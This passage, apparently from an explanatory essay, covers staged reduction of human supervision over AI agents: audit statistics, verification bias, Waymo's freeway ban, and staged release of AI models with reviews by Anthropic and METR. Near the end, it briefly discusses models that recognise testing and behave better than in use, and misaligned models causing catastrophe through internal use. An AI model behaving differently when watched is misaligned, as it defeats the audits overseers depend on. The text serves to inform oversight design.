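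| Step | Evidence that should permit it | What should reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| From shadow running to full review | Reviewing the agent's work would take less time than doing it, at the error rate the comparison found | People and the agent together make more costly errors than people did alone |
| From full review to a sample | Audits show that the error rate is below the checking threshold | The sample contains more errors than a limit set in advance, or a single disastrous one |
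| From a sample to working alone | The sample stays within the limit through busy periods and unusual invoices, and the firm can recover wrong payments | Complaints rise, an audit fails, or the agent or its work changes |

The firm needs its strongest evidence before it moves to a sample, because most payments go out unreviewed from then on.

It should also decide in advance how many errors will trigger a return to full review, since a manager who has seen months of savings will be tempted to explain away a bad month. Suppose reviewers examine 100 of the 1,000 payments each month, catch 70% of the errors among them, and return to full review if they find two or more. If the agent is wrong 0.5% of the time, they will return to full review unnecessarily about one month in twenty. If its error rate jumps to 5%, they will notice within a month 87% of the time. But the agent will have made about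 50 wrong payments that month, and the reviewers will have seen only a few of them.

### How many clean audits are enough?

Suppose a share q of the agent's payments are wrong, and an auditor who examines a payment always finds the error if there is one. A randomly chosen payment then passes with probability 1 − q, and k of them all pass with probability (1 − q)ᵏ. The firm wants to rule out error rates so high that a clean run would have been a fluke. If it defines a fluke as something that happens 5% of the time, the highest rate it can't rule out is the one for which

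(1 − q)ᵏ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives k × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so

q ≈ 3/k

By the statistical rule of three, after 300 clean audits the firm can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. This means that a system with a higher error rate would have passed all 300 audits at most 5% of the time. The probability that the error rate is below 1% also depends on what the firm knew beforehand, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

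Lijo applies the rule to the checking threshold of 0.85% from the earlier example and gets 352 clean audits. He concludes that "autonomy is earned by checking" rather than by leaderboard position, because the audits must cover the same kind of work the system will do alone.

The test is also hard for a good system to pass:

| True error rate | Chance that 352 perfect audits find no error |
|---|---|
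| 2% | 0.08% |
| 0.85% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 70% |

In Lijo's example, a system that is wrong 0.5% of the time is good enough to leave unchecked, but it would fail this test five times out of six. If the firm instead plans to allow one error, it needs about 560 audits, and the same system would still pass only 23% of the time. A nearly competent system may therefore stay under review long after it has become good enough to work alone.

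The firm must not simply restart the count after each error, because with enough restarts even a bad system will eventually produce 352 clean outputs in a row.

### Auditors who miss errors

Real auditors don't find every error. If an auditor catches a share s of them, she finds one in a share q × s of the outputs she examines, so a clean run puts a limit on q × s instead of on q. The rule becomes

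q ≈ 3/(k × s)

If she catches only half of the errors, certifying a rate below 0.85% takes 706 clean audits instead of 352.

A catch rate that low is realistic because the errors are so rare. A system with an error rate of 0.85% makes about three errors in 352 outputs. In the experiment with tools in cluttered pictures, people missed 30% of the tools when one picture in a hundred contained one. At that miss rate, the firm would need about 504 clean audits.

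Less thorough audits can take less time overall, even though more of them are needed. In Lijo's model, an auditor who needs an average of five minutes to find an error catches half of the errors in about three and a half minutes and 95% of them in fifteen. The 706 short audits would take about 41 hours, and the 371 thorough audits would take about 93. The short audits would take less time because auditors find errors fastest in their first minutes on a draft.

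But the firm can rely on short audits only if it knows the catch rate. If it believes its auditors catch half of the errors but they catch only a quarter, 706 clean audits show only that the error rate is below about 1.7%, twice the threshold. Thorough audits leave less room for such a mistake. Planting errors can help measure the catch rate, as long as they are about as hard to find as real ones.

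### When the record misleads

While people review every output, the errors they record are the obvious evidence for deciding whether to reduce supervision. But the share of errors they catch may fall during this stage, for the reasons covered so far. Suppose an agent is wrong 3% of the time, and reviewers catch 80% of its errors in the first month but only 40% a year later. The number of errors they record falls from 24 per thousand outputs to 12. A manager would conclude that the agent has become twice as reliable, although its error rate hasn't changed. She might then give it more freedom just as its reviewers have become worse at catching its errors.

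Reviewers may also take a promotion as a sign that the system rarely errs, and reduce their effort too much. Qi and Wang analyse the effects of correcting workers' beliefs about an AI. Correction is particularly valuable to the firm when workers overrate the AI. When they underrate it, correction doesn't always raise profit, since their extra care may have been useful. This suggests that a firm should tell reviewers the measured error rate whenever it relaxes supervision, instead of just announcing that the system has passed.

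A different problem is that a supervisor who overrides the system may never find out who was right. In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, de Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) model a decision maker who supervises a machine through a long series of decisions, such as whether to perform a biopsy. If a doctor orders a biopsy, she learns whether the patient has the disease, and so whether the machine was right. If she decides against one, she learns nothing, and her opinion of the machine doesn't change. They call this verification bias.

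Suppose an AI system recommends biopsies for 100 patients who look healthy to a doctor, and 30 of them have cancer. If she overrules every recommendation, she never sees that the system was right about 30 patients and wrong about 70. She stays confident in her own judgment because acting on it prevented the biopsies that could have shown her mistakes.

De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that a person supervising a machine may hesitate forever, regularly overruling it but never ignoring it completely. She may also wrongly come to believe that the machine is better than she is. Hesitation would keep a good system at the full-review stage, while the wrong belief could lead a hospital to let a bad system work alone. Seeing more cases of the same kind may not correct either mistake.

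The hospital can avoid this problem by finding out what happened to some patients regardless of whether they had a biopsy, for example by scanning a random sample of them again six months later. A firm can do the same with payments that reviewers blocked, by asking the suppliers whether the firm owed the money. Shadow running doesn't solve the problem by itself, because only the human decisions take effect. A bank that tests a lending system in the background never learns whether the applicants its staff rejected would have repaid.

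### New versions and new uses

The rule of three assumes that the system's future work resembles a random sample of the work that people audited. A new version of the model breaks this assumption. A firm that audits 100 outputs a month needs three and a half months to reach 352, so it will never finish if the developer replaces the model every three months and the firm starts again each time.

An organization can save time auditing a new version of a system by keeping the inputs from the previous audit and running the new version on them. If an output hasn't changed, nobody needs to audit it again. This works well for payments, where a program can compare the amount and the recipient, but less well for reports, which a model may word differently every time. The old inputs also have to be typical of current work, and the developer must not have used them to improve the new version.

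A new use is harder to handle because there may be no earlier evidence. An agent that has correctly paid 10,000 supplier invoices may still fail on employees' expense claims, which look similar but follow different rules. The firm should go back to shadow running for expense claims but has no reason to stop the agent from paying invoices.

Wider use can also reveal failures that were too rare to show up before. If testers give a model 10,000 tasks without a serious failure, they can be about 95% confident, by the rule of three, that its serious failure rate is below 0.03%. At a rate of 0.03%, 100 million customer tasks would still produce about 30,000 serious failures.

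### Waymo's driverless cars

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, reduced human supervision over many years. At first, employees called safety drivers sat behind the wheel and could take over, like drivers supervising cars with driver assistance. In 2017, Waymo started testing some cars near Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat. It opened driverless rides to the public there in 2020, added other cities, and began carrying public passengers on freeways in November 2025.

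Deaths are too rare to guide the early steps. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation used the rule of three to calculate that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that they kill no more often than American drivers. Injury crashes are far more common, so they provide evidence sooner. People also usually learn about them whether or not a supervisor was paying attention, so they are better evidence than reviewers' records.

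According to company figures reported in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026), Waymo's cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. That implies about 185 injury crashes instead of about 1,026. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, considers the results promising but advises caution about the method, which depends on an estimate of how often people would have crashed over the same distance. An independent study of roughly 50 million miles, covered in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

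Despite this record, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026. Three cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and a separate incident had involved highway patrol vehicles. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and corrective steps. The department called the repeated incursions an imminent hazard and will keep the ban until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem.

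The crash figures don't contradict the ban, because an average over 271 million miles can hide a serious weakness in a situation that makes up a tiny share of those miles. Freeways were also a recent addition. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reports that Waymo had allowed freeway driving in only five of its 13 areas, so most of the evidence presumably came from ordinary streets.

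The response was close to what staged deployment recommends, since it in effect moved the cars back a stage only on the roads where they had failed. Waymo also paused freeway rides in other states, where California's order doesn't apply, but continued to operate on city streets. It said it would continue testing with trained specialists, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026).

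The return to freeways after the incidents in May looks less successful, since the problem came back. Miles driven would be a poor test of whether the cars are ready for the next attempt. To be 95% confident that its cars wrongly enter fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need them to encounter about 3,000 closures without a mistake. If a car met one closure every 1,000 freeway miles, that would take about three million miles. Waymo could test closures faster on a track, but only the kinds its engineers had thought of.

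### Limited release of AI models

AI developers also widen access in steps. In 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest, while it watched for misuse. Developers now commonly use a new model themselves first, then give outside testers or selected customers access before everyone else. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers a model the company hadn't released, known only as "Model 2", and describes a review that takes place before the company starts using a model internally.

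That review matters because internal use isn't necessarily the safest stage. The report argues that misaligned models are more likely to cause a catastrophe through use inside the company than through use by customers. Internal use can include work on the company's own software and on future models. A developer that starts with its own staff limits how many people can misuse a model, but it may be starting with the riskiest use if the model itself is misaligned.

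METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and thought the evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment. They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but METR changed none of its conclusions.

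Whether a finding of low risk will hold for the next model depends on why the risk was low. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 5% chance of trying to cause a catastrophe and a 0.1% chance of being capable of it, and that the safeguards have a 50% chance of failing. If these chances are independent, the risk is 0.0025%. If a more capable successor has a 10% chance of being able to cause the catastrophe, the risk rises a hundredfold to 0.25%, even with the same chance of misalignment and the same safeguards. A good record at one stage can therefore be almost worthless as evidence of safety at the next, since the earlier model may have done no harm only because it lacked the capability.

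Relying on limited capabilities also requires measuring them, which is getting harder. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved, and METR couldn't put an upper limit on its abilities from these tasks. METR judged from other evidence that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. By November, METR was less reassured about the models that Anthropic had in mid-July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from them had been low, but judged that they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

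Safeguards can fail unnoticed too. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an independent commentary, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers meant to limit help with known chemical and biological weapons. A clean record from those months would have been weaker evidence than it seemed, because a safeguard people relied on wasn't fully working.

A model may also recognise when someone is testing it and behave better than usual. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its risk assessment, along with the possibility that dangerous abilities or tendencies appear suddenly as models grow. An invoice agent that makes honest mistakes will also make them during an audit, so a random sample of its work is informative. But if a model behaves differently when tested, more clean test results don't solve the problem, because they aren't a sample of how it will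 behave in use.

### The cost of waiting

Delaying deployment can also harm people if a system is already better than the people it would replace. Waymo's figures imply about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. If the same difference held on new roads, a delay that left human drivers to cover 100 million more miles would lead to about 310 additional injury crashes. In 2017, Kalra and David Groves, also of RAND, argued that allowing self-driving cars once they are slightly safer than the average driver would save more lives than waiting until they are nearly perfect.

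A firm that insists on 95% confidence before taking any step may wait too long. Suppose there is a 90% chance that driverless cars in a new city would match Waymo's record, and a 10% chance that they would injure people twice as often as human drivers. Averaged over both possibilities, introducing them would prevent about 2.4 injury crashes per million miles, so it would be worth doing even though 90% confidence is below the firm's threshold.

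But the city could run a small trial instead of banning the cars or allowing them everywhere. Over the first million miles, it should expect fewer than one injury crash if the cars are good and seven or eight if they are bad. The city could therefore probably tell which they are, with about four extra injury crashes if they are bad. A small trial is most useful when people can measure the harm quickly and stop before much more occurs.

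The people put at risk by a trial of self-driving cars may not be those who benefit, and pedestrians haven't agreed to take part. That is a reason for a regulator, rather than the company, to set the trial's conditions, but delaying deployment still has drawbacks.

For AI models, the argument for moving quickly is strongest when an error affects one user and someone can correct it. It is much weaker when an error could be catastrophic, because a developer can't learn from a few catastrophes and then go back a stage. Developers also can't always reverse a release. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but once people have downloaded a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), nobody can recall every copy.
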